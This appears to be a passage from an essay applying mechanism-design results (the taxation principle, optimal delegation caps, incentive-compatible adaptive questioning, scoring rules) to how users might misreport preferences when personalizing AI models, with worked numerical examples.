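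Some people respond to a crude learner by separating their activity. Participants in the music study by Cen and colleagues described keeping several accounts for different moods or switching to a private browsing mode. This gives the learner several simple tastes to fit instead of one complicated one, and may not involve any false ratings.

### A provider with another aim

Suppose a user values a brisk model at 2 and a chatty one at 1. The provider earns more when conversations run long, so the learner adds a bonus of 1.5 to the chatty model's score. If the user reports honestly, the chatty model wins by 2.5 to 2. To get the brisk model, the user has to exaggerate their preference for it, for example by reporting its value as 3.

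A more accurate learner would not solve this problem, because it could learn the user's scores exactly and still choose the chatty model. With a penalty, pooling or a simple reward model, the provider might be pleased that a user got what they wanted, but here the user's gain leaves the provider worse off. Eliaz and Spiegler mention other conflicts like this, such as a content provider with a political agenda or a platform that sells personal data used to set prices. A user may then prefer to disclose as little as possible, even if disclosure would improve the recommendations.

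The effect of a content limit depends on whether it varies with the user's report. A provider that bans swearing for everyone only removes some models from M, so the baseline proof still holds for the rest. Users who want an assistant that swears won't get one, but they can't gain by misreporting their preferences. If the provider instead allows swearing only for users who say they enjoy rough humor, someone who wants the swearing but finds rough humor dull has a reason to say they enjoy it.

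### Shrinkage and what the user knows

A few hasty ratings are weak evidence of a person's preferences. This is a good argument for shrinkage, which pulls estimates toward the average, and it might seem that users should welcome it. Eliaz and Spiegler quote the standard statistical case that an estimate based only on the available data has little bias but varies a lot, and that accepting some bias can reduce the total error.

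The humor example shows how much pooling can help. Suppose that tastes vary around the population mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that random error in a user's average rating has the same standard deviation. Giving equal weight to the user's average rating and the population mean is then best for users in general. The average squared error is 0.16 when the learner uses only the individual's ratings and 0.08 with pooling. Even our user at 0.8, who is unusually far from the mean, does better with pooling, which reduces their expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.13.

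If this user knows that their taste is 0.8 and the rating scale has no cap, they can do better still by adding 0.6 to each rating. This cancels the pull toward the mean while keeping the reduction in random error, and their expected squared error falls to 0.04. They gain because they know more about their taste than the model can learn from their ratings.

A user without that extra knowledge has no incentive to misreport. Suppose a user has never thought about humor in an assistant, and all they know about their taste comes from the same noisy reactions that they passed on as ratings. If those reactions average 0.8 and the user knows that most people are closer to 0.2, their best guess is also 0.5, so reporting honestly gives them the model they would have chosen.

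*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that behaving literally can be a poor choice for a person just because they know more than their labels reveal, even when they and the machine have the same goal. In the paper's example, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

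Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each is worth 1. But if the robot assumes that the person makes what they like best, it will take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. Making two staples would honestly show which item the person prefers, but not how weak that preference is.

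Exaggerating can also make the estimate less accurate. A user may believe their taste is 0.8 when it is really 0.5. Honest ratings would give an estimate of 0.35, whereas reporting 1.4 gives 0.8, which is twice as far off. The user may also misjudge how much weight the learner puts on their report. If that weight is actually 0.8, a user with a true taste of 0.8 who reports 1.4 gets an estimate of 1.16, whereas honesty would have given 0.68.

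People seem to act on the incentive despite these risks. Cen and colleagues promised half of their participants personalized recommendations at the end of the study and told the rest only that the study would use their behavior to learn about people's musical preferences. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure. In a survey afterward, nearly half the participants reported adjusting their behavior on the platforms they normally use. The experiment held the actual recommendations constant, so it shows that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but it does not show whether adapting gets them better music.

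### Letting users set the strength

If users exaggerate because the learner personalizes too weakly, the provider could let them choose the strength themselves. Liu and colleagues describe a way to do this for the penalty without retraining. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score. Their method combines the scores from the trained model and the reference model as

λ × trained + (1 − λ) × reference,

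where λ is a number that the provider or the user can set. At 0 the user gets the reference model, at 1 the trained model, and above 1 something further from the reference than the trained model is. The result approximates a model trained with penalty β/λ. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to produce an answer. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the idea to image generators.

Setting λ to 3 has the same effect as tripling every reward gap. The user who likes terse replies can therefore report their true gap of 2, set λ to 3, and get terse replies about 80% of the time. Being able to set λ makes honesty optimal for some users. If a user minds distance from the reference model a third as much as the provider assumed, then at λ = 3 the learner maximizes that user's own utility, and the baseline proof applies.

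Changing λ scales every preference at once, though. Suppose the same user prefers jokes by a gap of 1, and the reference model jokes in half its answers. At λ = 1 they get jokes 73% of the time, but raising λ to 3 to get terser replies increases this to 95%. If that is too many jokes for them, they are better off leaving λ at 1 and exaggerating only their preference for terse replies.

Separate controls avoid this. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, tested controls for particular tastes, such as a preference for luxury or budget restaurants. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen multiple of a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it writes. One version gave users a slider. Another showed them sample answers at different strengths and had them pick repeatedly until their choice settled. A third inferred the strength from the sentiment of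 their replies.

Users have little reason to lie with the slider, because its position is an instruction and they can see the effect. The same is true of the samples if people choose among answers they might actually get. The third version brings back the original problem, since a user can feign annoyance to push the setting further. The study had only 14 participants and didn't test for strategic behavior. Its results suggested that such controls could match people's tastes better than prompting alone, but participants disagreed about how much control they wanted.

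A dial for the weight on the user's own data would be less effective than a slider for the taste itself, because the user could increase the influence of their ratings but couldn't specify their taste directly. In the humor example, the best the user whose taste is 0.8 could do with the dial is raise the weight from 0.5 to about 0.69, which would lower their expected squared error from 0.13 to 0.11. Exaggerating their ratings instead would lower it to 0.04.

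If a reward model has only one weight for length, no setting of a strength dial will give the user both short factual answers and long stories. The dial also won't settle a disagreement between the user and the provider. If the provider caps the dial at 2 to keep replies from being too terse, the user can report a gap of 3 and get the same 80% as before. To enforce its limit, the provider has to restrict which models users can obtain through any combination of settings and reports.

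## Why every scheme for one user amounts to a menu

A provider can ask for comparisons, ratings, a written profile or a slider position, and weigh the answers however it likes. Any such scheme gives the user a menu, which is the set of models they can obtain by choosing what to report. If the user understands the scheme and cares only about the resulting model, the menu is the only part of the scheme that matters to them.

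### The taxation principle

Let R be all the reports a user could send, and let g(r) be the model that the provider's rule produces from report r. The menu is

A = {g(r) : r in R}.

A user of type θ chooses the report r that maximizes u(g(r), θ). Every report produces a model in A, and every model in A is produced by some report, so the user's best report gets them their favorite model in A. They would have picked the same model if the provider had offered them all of A as a menu. Two schemes with the same menu therefore give the user the same model, though the results may differ if the user has two equal favorites. This also applies to a long questionnaire, because a complete plan for answering it counts as one report.

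Economists call this the taxation principle. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, credit it to Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet and explain it with a monopolist who sells to buyers with private tastes. The seller could ask each buyer to report their tastes and then assign a quantity and a price. It could get the same result by posting a price for every quantity and letting buyers choose, much as a government posts a tax schedule. Without payments, the price list is just a list of outcomes. Martimort and Stole note that the parties could communicate in English, in French or without words, and it would make no difference as long as the same outcomes were available. The argument still works if training involves chance, so that one report can lead to several models. Each item on the menu is then a lottery over models.

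The menu can be much larger than the set of models that honest users receive. The user in the earlier example who likes terse replies gets them only 7% of the time by reporting honestly. But if the learner accepts any reward gap, its menu ranges from almost no terse replies to almost all terse replies. A user who understands this can choose any model on it, so the penalty restrains only users who don't know how to get around it. If the learner instead treats every gap above 3 as 3, no report can raise the share of terse replies above about 17%.

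*Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) notes that menus and truthful direct mechanisms are equivalent once we fix how people choose between equally good options. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes two conventions for this. Under the "benevolence hypothesis", an indifferent person picks whatever suits the designer best. The cautious alternative judges a rule by the worst thing an indifferent person might do. According to *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026), the revelation principle relies on the first convention unless the designer can set payments freely. A provider enforcing a safety limit would be wise to use the cautious one.

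### Limits that stay fixed and limits that move

Giving users their favorite model within fixed limits is strategyproof, as the baseline proof showed. The menu argument proves the converse, that every strategyproof rule works this way. The menu is the set of all models that some report would produce. Under a strategyproof rule, no type prefers another model on the menu to the one it gets by reporting truthfully, so each type receives its favorite model from a menu that doesn't depend on its report.

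A provider can set sensible limits and still reward false reports. Suppose it allows bluntness up to 8 on a scale of 10, trains each model on the user's report, and replaces any model above 8 with a default at 5. A user who wants 9 gets 5 by saying so and 8 by saying 8. The menu is everything from 0 to 8, so this user does better with the false report. If the provider instead gives people who ask for more than 8 a model at 8, the menu stays the same and honest reporting becomes optimal. Users who knew the rule get the same model as before, and those who didn't no longer get a worse one for reporting honestly.

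When a limit depends on the user's report, users have a reason to imitate those it exempts, as with the rule that allowed swearing only for users who said they enjoy rough humor. If a provider withholds exact drug doses except from users whose questions read like a clinician's, a model that gives exact doses is on every user's menu, and the provider has in effect lifted the limit for anyone willing to use clinical vocabulary.

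The rule may look safe on past data, because people had no reason to imitate clinicians before the limit depended on sounding like one. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 want the doses for a harmful purpose, and 18 of them used to reveal this by how they asked. Of the 982 users who looked harmless, 2 were dangerous, or about 0.2%. Once all 20 learn to ask in the approved style, all 1,000 users look harmless and 2% of them are dangerous, about ten times the earlier share.

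The provider could bundle the doses with something that imitators dislike. If the clinician's model also answers in dense medical shorthand, a lay user who values the doses at 3 and minds the shorthand by 1 will still imitate a clinician, but one who minds it by 4 won't. This deters people according to how much they dislike shorthand, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are. Having to keep up the imitation over many conversations could be a stronger deterrent, provided the user has to live with the result.

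### Users who want the same model

Bundling fails when two users rank every model the same way. Consider a toxicologist and a would-be poisoner who both want the most detailed answers about a certain poison. Their types, θ and θ′, differ in purpose but not in preferences over models. Suppose the toxicologist chooses model a from the menu and the poisoner chooses b. Each could have chosen the other's model, so their shared ranking must place a at least as high as b and b at least as high as a. The provider can therefore give them different models only if both users are indifferent between the two.

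The proof depends only on the menu, so no sequence of questions can get around it. Asking "why do you want to know?" helps only when people with different answers prefer different models. A toxicologist may want citations and warnings about interactions that a poisoner has no use for. But if the model that includes them also gives the poisoner everything he wants, and he can easily skip them, he loses nothing by asking for them.

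The exception for indifference can help the provider. Someone who never asks about weapons doesn't care whether their model would refuse to discuss them, so the provider can withhold that subject without making them less satisfied. Kleiner (2022) mentions in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* that outcomes the person choosing can't tell apart can still matter to the designer. The exception doesn't help with the poisoner, who isn't indifferent.

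Economists have studied a starker conflict, in which a person's preference doesn't depend on what they know. A department that always wants more money will describe its projects in whatever way brings the most, so a head office gains nothing by consulting it alone. Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, analyze two such departments competing for one budget. The head office can do better than deciding by itself only if one department's information also helps predict the other's returns. That gain depends on having a second reporter, which a provider training a model on one person's feedback lacks.

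### Honest requests for restricted behavior

A strategyproof rule removes a user's reason to lie about wanting restricted behavior, but it doesn't stop them from wanting it. A user who wants instructions for making a poison can honestly ask for them whatever the menu contains. If the menu contains every model, they get the instructions, and if it excludes models that would give them, they get the closest alternative the provider allows. Whether the provider releases something it meant to withhold therefore depends only on what is on the menu.

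Training a model on one person's feedback can weaken its refusals, even on subjects the feedback didn't cover. A user's sincerity is therefore little evidence that their model is safe. The provider needs to know what every report could produce, including reports it never expected. Even 50 comparisons allow 2⁵⁰ patterns of answers, about a quadrillion, so the provider can't test every resulting model. It can instead limit every personalized model after training, for example with a separate filter on outputs. This bounds the whole menu, and the provider doesn't have to predict what users will send.

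Providers may also be tempted to penalize the request itself, for instance by tightening limits on anyone who asks for restricted behavior. Users who know this will stop asking and instead make whichever more innocent-looking request gets them the best model. The provider then loses truthful information about what people want, and it mostly penalizes people who didn't know the rule. A penalty may be justified when a request reveals an immediate danger, but the provider is then using the report as evidence about the person and should expect fewer honest reports.

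### How much the user should be allowed to choose

Offering only one model would let a provider enforce its limits, but it would waste what users know about themselves, some of which the provider would like to act on. Choosing a menu for a better-informed person, without using payments, is a problem economists call optimal delegation. Kleiner traces the literature to a 1977 thesis by Bengt Holmström and lists Melumad and Shibano (1991) and Alonso and Matouschek (2008) among the important later contributions. Much of this work is about when the best menu is an interval, meaning every option between two limits. Spending caps for managers and price ceilings for monopolists are familiar examples.

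Suppose models differ only in how frankly they discuss medication. Let t be the frankness that the provider would choose for a user if it knew everything the user knows, such as the user's level of experience. The provider knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user knows t but wants slightly more, t + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the model's frankness and that side's ideal.

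With free choice, the user takes t + b, so the provider always loses b². If the provider offers a single model, the best one is at 0.5, and the provider's expected loss is the variance of t, 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now let the provider allow everything up to a cap c. Users with t below c − b get their ideal, which costs the provider b² each. Everyone else takes c, which costs it (t − c)². The expected loss is

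L(c) = b² × (c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3.

The slope of the expected loss with respect to the cap c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. At that cap, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3.

With b at 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. Users with t below 0.6 choose freely, and the rest all get 0.8. The expected loss is 0.029, compared with 0.040 under free choice and 0.083 with one fixed model. A cap of 0.8 is best because the users it limits have t spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. The provider can't tell them apart, so it does best by giving them all their average t, which is 0.8.

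| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with free choice | Loss with one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the cap matters little and almost any reasonable menu beats a single model. At a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to 0.5, which is below what every user wants, so everyone gets the same model and the provider gains nothing by asking. Users also do worse with a single model. At a bias of 0.2, their expected loss is 0.123 with the single model and 0.021 under the cap.

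The cap leaves some users with a lower value than either they or the provider would prefer. A user with t = 1 gets 0.8, although the provider would prefer 1 and the user would prefer 1.2. Adding a model at 1 for these users would raise the provider's expected loss from 0.029 to 0.035, because everyone with t above 0.7 has an ideal closer to 1 than to 0.8 and would take the new model.

Menus with gaps don't help here, and neither do lotteries. Kleiner shows that if the bias is constant and the distribution of types is log-concave, an interval is the best of all mechanisms, including random ones. (A density is log-concave when its logarithm never curves upward, as with the uniform and normal distributions.) *Random Cap* (2026), following Kováč and Mylovanov, gives the best cap as 1 − 2b because it takes the user's ideal, rather than the provider's, to be uniform between 0 and 1. Shifting the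 scale by b turns one formula into the other. If the designer can charge, a softer limit can replace the hard cap. Wei and Zou derive such a rule in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (2025), where a monopolist pays no tax on low prices and a rising tax on higher ones.

### When the provider doesn't know its users

The best cap depends on how t varies across users, which a provider with a new product may not know. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies which menu minimizes the largest loss that any distribution of t could cause. Among fixed menus, free choice is optimal if the bias b is at most 0.5, with a worst-case loss of b², and a single model is optimal otherwise. In the example, the provider's loss with the cap at 0.8 also never exceeds 0.04, so a cautious provider can keep the cap without increasing its worst-case loss, though a gain isn't guaranteed.

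Drawing the menu at random does better, because different menus work badly for different users. Let b be 0.5, and suppose no model goes above 1. Under free choice, the provider loses 0.25 on every user with t up to 0.5. If the provider instead offers free choice with probability 2/3 and otherwise imposes a single model at 0.25, its expected loss is at most 0.1875, whatever t is. The single model gives the provider a smaller loss than free choice when t is low and a larger one when t is high. Users still have no reason to lie, since they take their favorite from whichever menu they get. *Random Cap* finds that a randomly drawn cap is optimal when the designer knows only the average type. Few providers could tell two identical customers that they face different limits because of a random draw, so these results may be more useful for showing how much a provider loses from uncertainty than as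 designs.

### Several behaviors at once

A personalized model varies in more than one way, and Kleiner asks whether the provider should limit each behavior separately. His main example has two behaviors, which could be bluntness and humor. The user's ideal levels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the provider prefers each level to be lower than the user's ideal by b. The scales extend below zero, so a model can be more tactful or more serious than it would be at zero.

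If b is 0.5 or more, separate limits leave the user no choice, and the provider's expected loss is twice 1/12, or 0.167. Kleiner shows that the provider can do better by fixing the sum of the two behaviors at 1 − 2b and letting the user decide how to divide it. This works because the user and the provider disagree about the total but agree about the difference. If the user wants 0.6 more bluntness than humor, the provider wants that too.

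When b is 0.5, the sum must be 0. A user with ideals of 0.9 and 0.3 chooses the closest permitted model, at 0.3 and −0.3. The provider would have chosen 0.4 and −0.2, so its loss is 0.02. Separate limits would have given this user 0 and 0, with a loss of 0.20. Over all users, linking the behaviors halves the expected loss to 0.083, however large the bias is.

The gain grows with the number of behaviors. If the provider fixes the total of ten independent behaviors, the only remaining error is the difference between a user's average ideal and the average across all users, and the expected loss per behavior falls to 0.008. Kleiner cites Alex Frankel's more general result that, with enough independent decisions, a well-chosen limit on the total brings the designer's payoff per decision close to what it would be with full information. But independence is a strong assumption. People who like blunt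 answers may also like jokes, and if tastes for all ten behaviors rose and fell together, fixing the total would be no better than giving everyone the same model.

With a smaller bias, the best menu has a more complicated shape. At b = 0.25, separate caps leave an expected loss of 0.083, and the best cap on the sum, about 0.65, reduces this to 0.064. Kleiner proves that the provider can do better with a menu whose boundary curves inward, so that the rate at which users can trade bluntness for humor changes along it. Such a menu is not convex, where convex means that every blend of any two models on the menu is also on it. Separate caps and a cap on the sum both give convex menus, and in this example no convex menu is optimal for any bias between 0 and 0.5.

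Kleiner also works out when a convex menu is optimal, assuming squared losses and a smooth boundary. Users whose ideal lies outside the menu take the nearest permitted model, so everyone along a line running straight out from the boundary gets the same one. The menu has to pass two tests:

- Inside it, making any type of user slightly better off must not reduce the provider's expected payoff, after counting the effect on what other types choose.
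- Along each outward line, the provider must have nothing to gain from giving the users farthest out a little more, or from moving the boundary itself.

On a single scale, these conditions reduce to the familiar ones for an interval to be optimal. A cap on a weighted sum is optimal when the same cap would be best for every group of users who differ only along the direction of the bias. Kleiner shows that this holds for two independent behaviors with the same symmetric, log-concave distribution whenever the bias is at least half the range of types.

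A stranger result is that every optimal mechanism uses lotteries when the two sides agree on a behavior but the provider cares little enough about it. Suppose both sides want the same answer length, but it matters much more to the user. The provider can then make the franker models' answers unpredictable in length but right on average. Only users who strongly want frankness will accept this, and the provider hardly minds the variation. This is an unattractive way to treat customers, and it works only because it makes the product worse for them.

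The case for linking weakens when the provider knows less. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that when the distribution of types is unknown, separate rules for each behavior give the best guarantee if each side's ideal depends on the type in the same way for every behavior. Kleiner reports that Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) find convex menus to be the robust choice for a designer unsure of the other party's preferences. A budget also lets a user who doesn't care about humor give it all up and use the whole allowance on bluntness. Kleiner's example rules out this kind of arbitrage by giving both behaviors equal importance.

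The budget should link only the behaviors a provider is willing to trade. A provider might accept more bluntness in return for fewer jokes, but it wouldn't let a model give instructions for making a poison in return for anything. It can exclude such instructions from every model.

### Commitment, knowledge and outside evidence

All of this requires the provider to keep its word. Under the cap of 0.8, someone who honestly reports t = 0.3 expects a model at 0.5, but once the provider knows t, it would rather supply 0.3. Someone who reports t = 1 expects 0.8, although both sides would prefer a model above the cap. If users expect the provider to adjust the model after reading their reports, they will distort the reports to compensate, and the reports will lose most of their information.

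With b at 0.2, the most informative equilibrium has only two reports. Users with t below 0.1 say "low" and get 0.05, the average for their group, and the rest say "high" and get 0.55. A user at exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains by switching. The provider's expected loss is 0.061, about twice what it would be if it could commit to the cap. A provider that can't commit to limiting how it uses what it learns therefore does worse by both its own standards and its users'.

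The argument also assumes a single provider. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) explain that when several organizations deal with the same person, what that person wants from one depends on what the others offer, and the usual revelation principle fails. A version of the menu argument still holds: each organization offers a set of contracts and the person chooses. But the sets become harder to design. A single provider can remove a model that no user would choose without changing anything, a property that *Selling to a principal and a budget-constrained agent* (2022) uses in a related proof. When there are two providers, such a model can still matter, because users might switch to it if the rival changed its offer. A user who can get franker answers elsewhere may also leave if the cap is too tight. Kleiner finds the same tension in price regulation, where a stricter ceiling makes some firms produce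 more and others shut down.

Real users rarely know the whole rule. A person who has discovered only a few useful reports chooses from a small part of the menu, and an inexperienced one may answer honestly and accept the result. *Robust Learning with Private Information* models people who settle for anything within ε of their best option. Under that assumption, the poisoner and the toxicologist can end up with different models as long as neither would gain more than ε by switching. Keeping the rule obscure may not widen the gap, because users share what they learn and those with the most to gain will search hardest. However little users know about the rule, they cannot obtain a model that isn't on the menu, so a limit on the menu holds without any assumption about how people behave.

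The last assumption is that anyone can send any report. Martimort and Stole point out that Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had already examined the revelation principle for cases where the available messages depend on a person's type. If only a nurse can supply a valid license number, the nurse's menu contains models that an impostor can't get, even when both want the same thing. The provider can also let one person's menu depend on information from others. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) states the taxation principle for auctions this way, with each bidder's menu depending only on the other bidders' valuations. In either case, the provider distinguishes two users by something neither can change by answering differently.

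## Adaptive questions and the user who steers them

A learner that can ask a user only 50 questions learns more by basing each one on the earlier answers. If a user has picked the shorter of two replies ten times in a row, another choice between a short reply and a very long one would reveal little. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, uses this approach to measure attitudes toward risk and delay. After every answer, the program updates its estimate of the person's preferences and picks the question expected to be most informative. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, it was faster and more accurate than established methods.

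In active learning, a model uses a person's earlier answers to choose its next question. This gives users a new reason to misreport, because they can use an early answer to influence which choices they get later. The menu argument still applies, but honest answers may not lead to the user's favorite item on the menu.

### How a false answer can pay

Suppose a provider wants to know how much a month of a premium voice is worth to a user. It offers a choice between the voice and a $4 credit. If the user chooses the voice, the provider infers that the voice is worth more than $4 to them and next offers the voice or a $6 credit. If they choose the credit, the provider offers the voice or a $2 credit. The provider then gives the user what they chose the second time.

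A user who values the voice at $3 and answers honestly takes the $4 credit over the voice, then chooses the voice over $2, and ends up with something worth $3. If they falsely choose the voice first, the second offer is $6, as it is for anyone who turns down $4, and they can take it.

### Carrying out one answer at random

Economists who run experiments usually pay people according to their answers, so that false answers cost them money. But paying for every answer can distort choices. An article from Ohio State University describes someone who makes several choices between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. Even if they hate risk, they might pick the stock every time, because a portfolio of stocks can be much safer than a single stock.

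The standard remedy is to pick one question at random and carry out the person's answer to it. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, prove that this is essentially the only incentive compatible way to pay people if we assume nothing about their preferences except statewise monotonicity. Statewise monotonicity means that a person likes one set of answers at least as much as another if it gives them something at least as good whichever question is drawn.

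With fixed questions, honest answers always pass this test. If the provider had planned from the start to ask about $4 and then $2, our user would do best by choosing the credit in the first question and the voice in the second, whichever choice the provider carried out. The assumption can still fail in practice. *Separated Decisions* reports that random payment became incentive compatible again when experimenters shuffled the rows of a list of choices and showed them on separate screens. An adaptive learner can't freely shuffle its questions, because each one depends on the answers before it.

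The argument for honesty also no longer holds when questions are adaptive. If the provider carries out the first answer, our user gets $4 by being honest and a voice worth $3 to them by lying. If it carries out the second, they get the voice by being honest and $6 by lying. Neither plan is better in both cases, so statewise monotonicity no longer implies that the user should be honest. On average, honesty is worth $3.50 and lying $4.50. Everyone who values the voice at less than $4 gains by the same lie, so they all choose the voice first and the provider learns nothing from that answer.

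Paying for one randomly chosen answer deters some lies, because the false answer may be the one chosen. Echenique and Prasad (2019) give an example in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, restated here as bets on the weather. A person first bets on rain or dry weather and wins $1 if right. The learner then offers a second bet, in which a correct guess pays $0.75 for the outcome the person chose first and $1.50 for the other. Someone who thinks dry weather is 70% likely expects $0.61 from betting honestly and $0.68 from betting on rain first and dry weather second. Someone who thinks it is 90% likely expects $0.79 from honesty and $0.73 from the lie, because the first bet on rain is more likely to lose.

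### A draw that the user can't influence

An experimenter can keep questions adaptive without rewarding lies. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, describe an earlier proposal in which the experimenter defines every question that might come up, asks only some of them, and then draws one from the full set. If the person has already answered that question, the experimenter carries out their answer. Otherwise, the person answers it on the spot.

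In our example, the full set contains the offers of $2, $4 and $6. An honest user gets the voice if the draw selects $2 and the credit if it selects $4 or $6, which is worth $4.33 on average. A user who falsely chooses the voice over $4 gets the voice if the draw selects $2 or $4 and the credit if it selects $6, which is worth $4 on average. The lie still changes which question the learner asks next, but it doesn't affect which offer the draw selects.

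If the full set is large, each answer is unlikely to count, so people may not answer carefully. The provider can reduce this problem by inferring some answers, since a user who takes $4 instead of the voice would presumably take $6 as well. With 1,000 possible amounts, the learner can halve the range ten times to find the point where the user switches, which determines their choice for any amount drawn. Honesty is still best, much as in a second-price auction, because the user's answers determine whether they accept the amount but not how large it is.

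Agranov and colleagues didn't use this method in their experiment, in which 300 people made choices for themselves and for others. Some early answers set the amounts in later questions, so participants could in principle have manipulated those amounts. The researchers consider this unlikely because the link was hard to detect and their estimates of people's attitudes to risk and delay resemble those in earlier studies. They also say that the papers introducing two other adaptive methods, including one by Chapman and colleagues, provide evidence that gaming is rare.

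This gives a provider only limited reassurance. The payments that participants could have raised went to someone else, and the study lasted about 25 minutes. A user who expects to use a model for months has more to gain by steering it and more time to learn how.

### Finding a person's price

Echenique and Prasad ask whether a learner can preserve the incentive to answer truthfully when its payments depend on where its questions lead. In their first setting, the goal is to find someone's certainty equivalent for a lottery, such as a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person likes exactly as much as the lottery. The learner offers $1, then $2, and so on, until the person takes the money.

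In this example, a learner offers a person $1, then $2, and so on up to $10, as an alternative to a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The questions stop when the person accepts an offer. If the learner pays out one randomly chosen answer, a person who accepts at $T gets that amount with probability 1/T and the lottery otherwise. For someone who values a gamble at its average, the lottery is worth $5. Accepting $5 is also worth $5 to them, while waiting for $6 is worth about $5.17 and waiting for $10 is worth $5.50. A more cautious person, whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, values the lottery at only $2.50 but also does best by waiting for $10, so the learner can't tell the two apart.

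Echenique and Prasad solve this by making the chance of receiving the sure amount fall steeply as the offers rise. They prove that if the chance falls fast enough, people overstate their certainty equivalent by about one step. The learner can correct for this overstatement and still get accurate information. It could instead ask for the true amount and add the step itself, as with the revelation principle.

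The proof requires the chance of receiving the money to shrink by a factor of more than 2M/(Kℓ) from each offer to the next. Here M is the largest difference in utility between the top and bottom prizes, K is the least utility that an extra dollar adds, and ℓ is the size of a step. On a list with n steps, M is at least n × K × ℓ, so the factor is at least 2n. With ten steps, the chance of receiving an offer of $6 would be less than 1 in 3 million, so people would have little reason to work out their best answer.

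The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The person who values the lottery at $5 could gain $1 by waiting for $6 and $2 by waiting for $7, so they will stop at $6 as long as each chance is less than half the one before. If each chance is a third of the one before, their chance of receiving the $6 is at most 0.4%.

The learner can ask fewer questions by halving the range of amounts each time instead of working through them in order, but paying out one randomly chosen answer doesn't make honesty the best strategy here either. Suppose the amounts run from $1 to $7 and the lottery is worth $3 to someone. The learner first asks them to choose between $4 and the lottery. If they answer every question honestly, they choose $4, the lottery and $3, which are worth $3.33 on average. If they answer as though the lottery were worth $5 to them, they choose the lottery, $6 and $5, which are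 worth $4.67 on average.

Echenique and Prasad instead base the payment only on the final result, with the same steeply falling chances. The number of questions needed to locate the certainty equivalent to within ε is then proportional to log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε when offers are made in order. With 1,000 possible amounts, the learner needs about ten questions instead of up to 1,000. But the general condition would then require the chance of payment to fall at least 2,000-fold from each amount to the next. Drawing the amount independently of the answers takes equally few questions and makes ordinary honesty optimal, so it seems better for a simple price.

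### Rewarding true probabilities

Echenique and Prasad's second setting concerns beliefs, such as how likely someone thinks rain is. It uses a scoring rule, a formula that pays a person according to the probability they report and what then happens. The rule is proper if misreporting their belief never raises their expected payment, and strictly proper if it always lowers it.

A common example pays 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability of rain. If the person's true belief is p, their expected payment is

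p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. A person whose true belief is 80% can expect a payment of 0.84 if they report 80% and 0.80 if they report 100%.

This works for people who care only about their average payment. A risk-averse person would move their report toward 50% to make the two payments more equal.

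### Learning beliefs from choices

A learner can infer people's beliefs from their choices between two sets of payments, without asking them to state a probability. Echenique and Prasad first describe a slow method that works for many kinds of preferences. The learner assigns an outcome to each possible type so that people prefer the outcomes assigned to types closer to their own. It shows the person two outcomes, keeps the one they choose, compares it with the next, and gives them the one left at the end.

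The learner presents a fixed menu two items at a time. Honest answers lead to the person's favorite item, so lying can't help. The menu's length is a problem, however. If there are five possible outcomes and the learner wants each probability to the nearest percentage point, there are about 4.6 million beliefs to consider.

A faster method estimates each outcome's probability separately by halving, which takes about 35 questions. For each outcome, the learner asks the user to choose between a bet that pays $1 if it happens and various sure amounts. If the learner carries out the user's last choice, the user can exaggerate the probability of the last outcome by choosing the bet until the sure amount is close to $1, then taking the money. Everyone gains by doing this whatever they believe, so the learner can't correct for it.

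Echenique and Prasad's own algorithm uses the spherical scoring rule, which takes the probability reported for the outcome that occurs and divides it by the length of the vector of reported probabilities. For a report of 80% rain and 20% dry weather, that length is √(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.825, so the report scores 0.97 if it rains and 0.24 if it doesn't. Someone who believes those probabilities expects a score of 0.825 from reporting them, and no other report would give them a higher expected score.

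The learner starts with the set of all beliefs the person might hold. In each round, it randomly picks a way to divide the remaining beliefs and chooses one belief on each side. It then offers the person a choice between the two sets of payments that the scoring rule assigns to those beliefs. The person's choice shows which side their belief is on, so the learner discards the other side. After the final round, it observes the weather and pays the person according to their last choice.

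Suppose the person who believes rain is 80% likely must choose between the payments for reporting 50% and those for reporting 90%. The first set is worth 0.707 to them and the second 0.817, so they choose the second. Only someone who puts the probability of rain above about 68% would make that choice, so the learner discards lower beliefs. If the person chooses the first set instead, the learner discards everything above 68%, and no later offer is worth more than 0.81 to them, whereas honest answers lead to offers worth close to 0.825.

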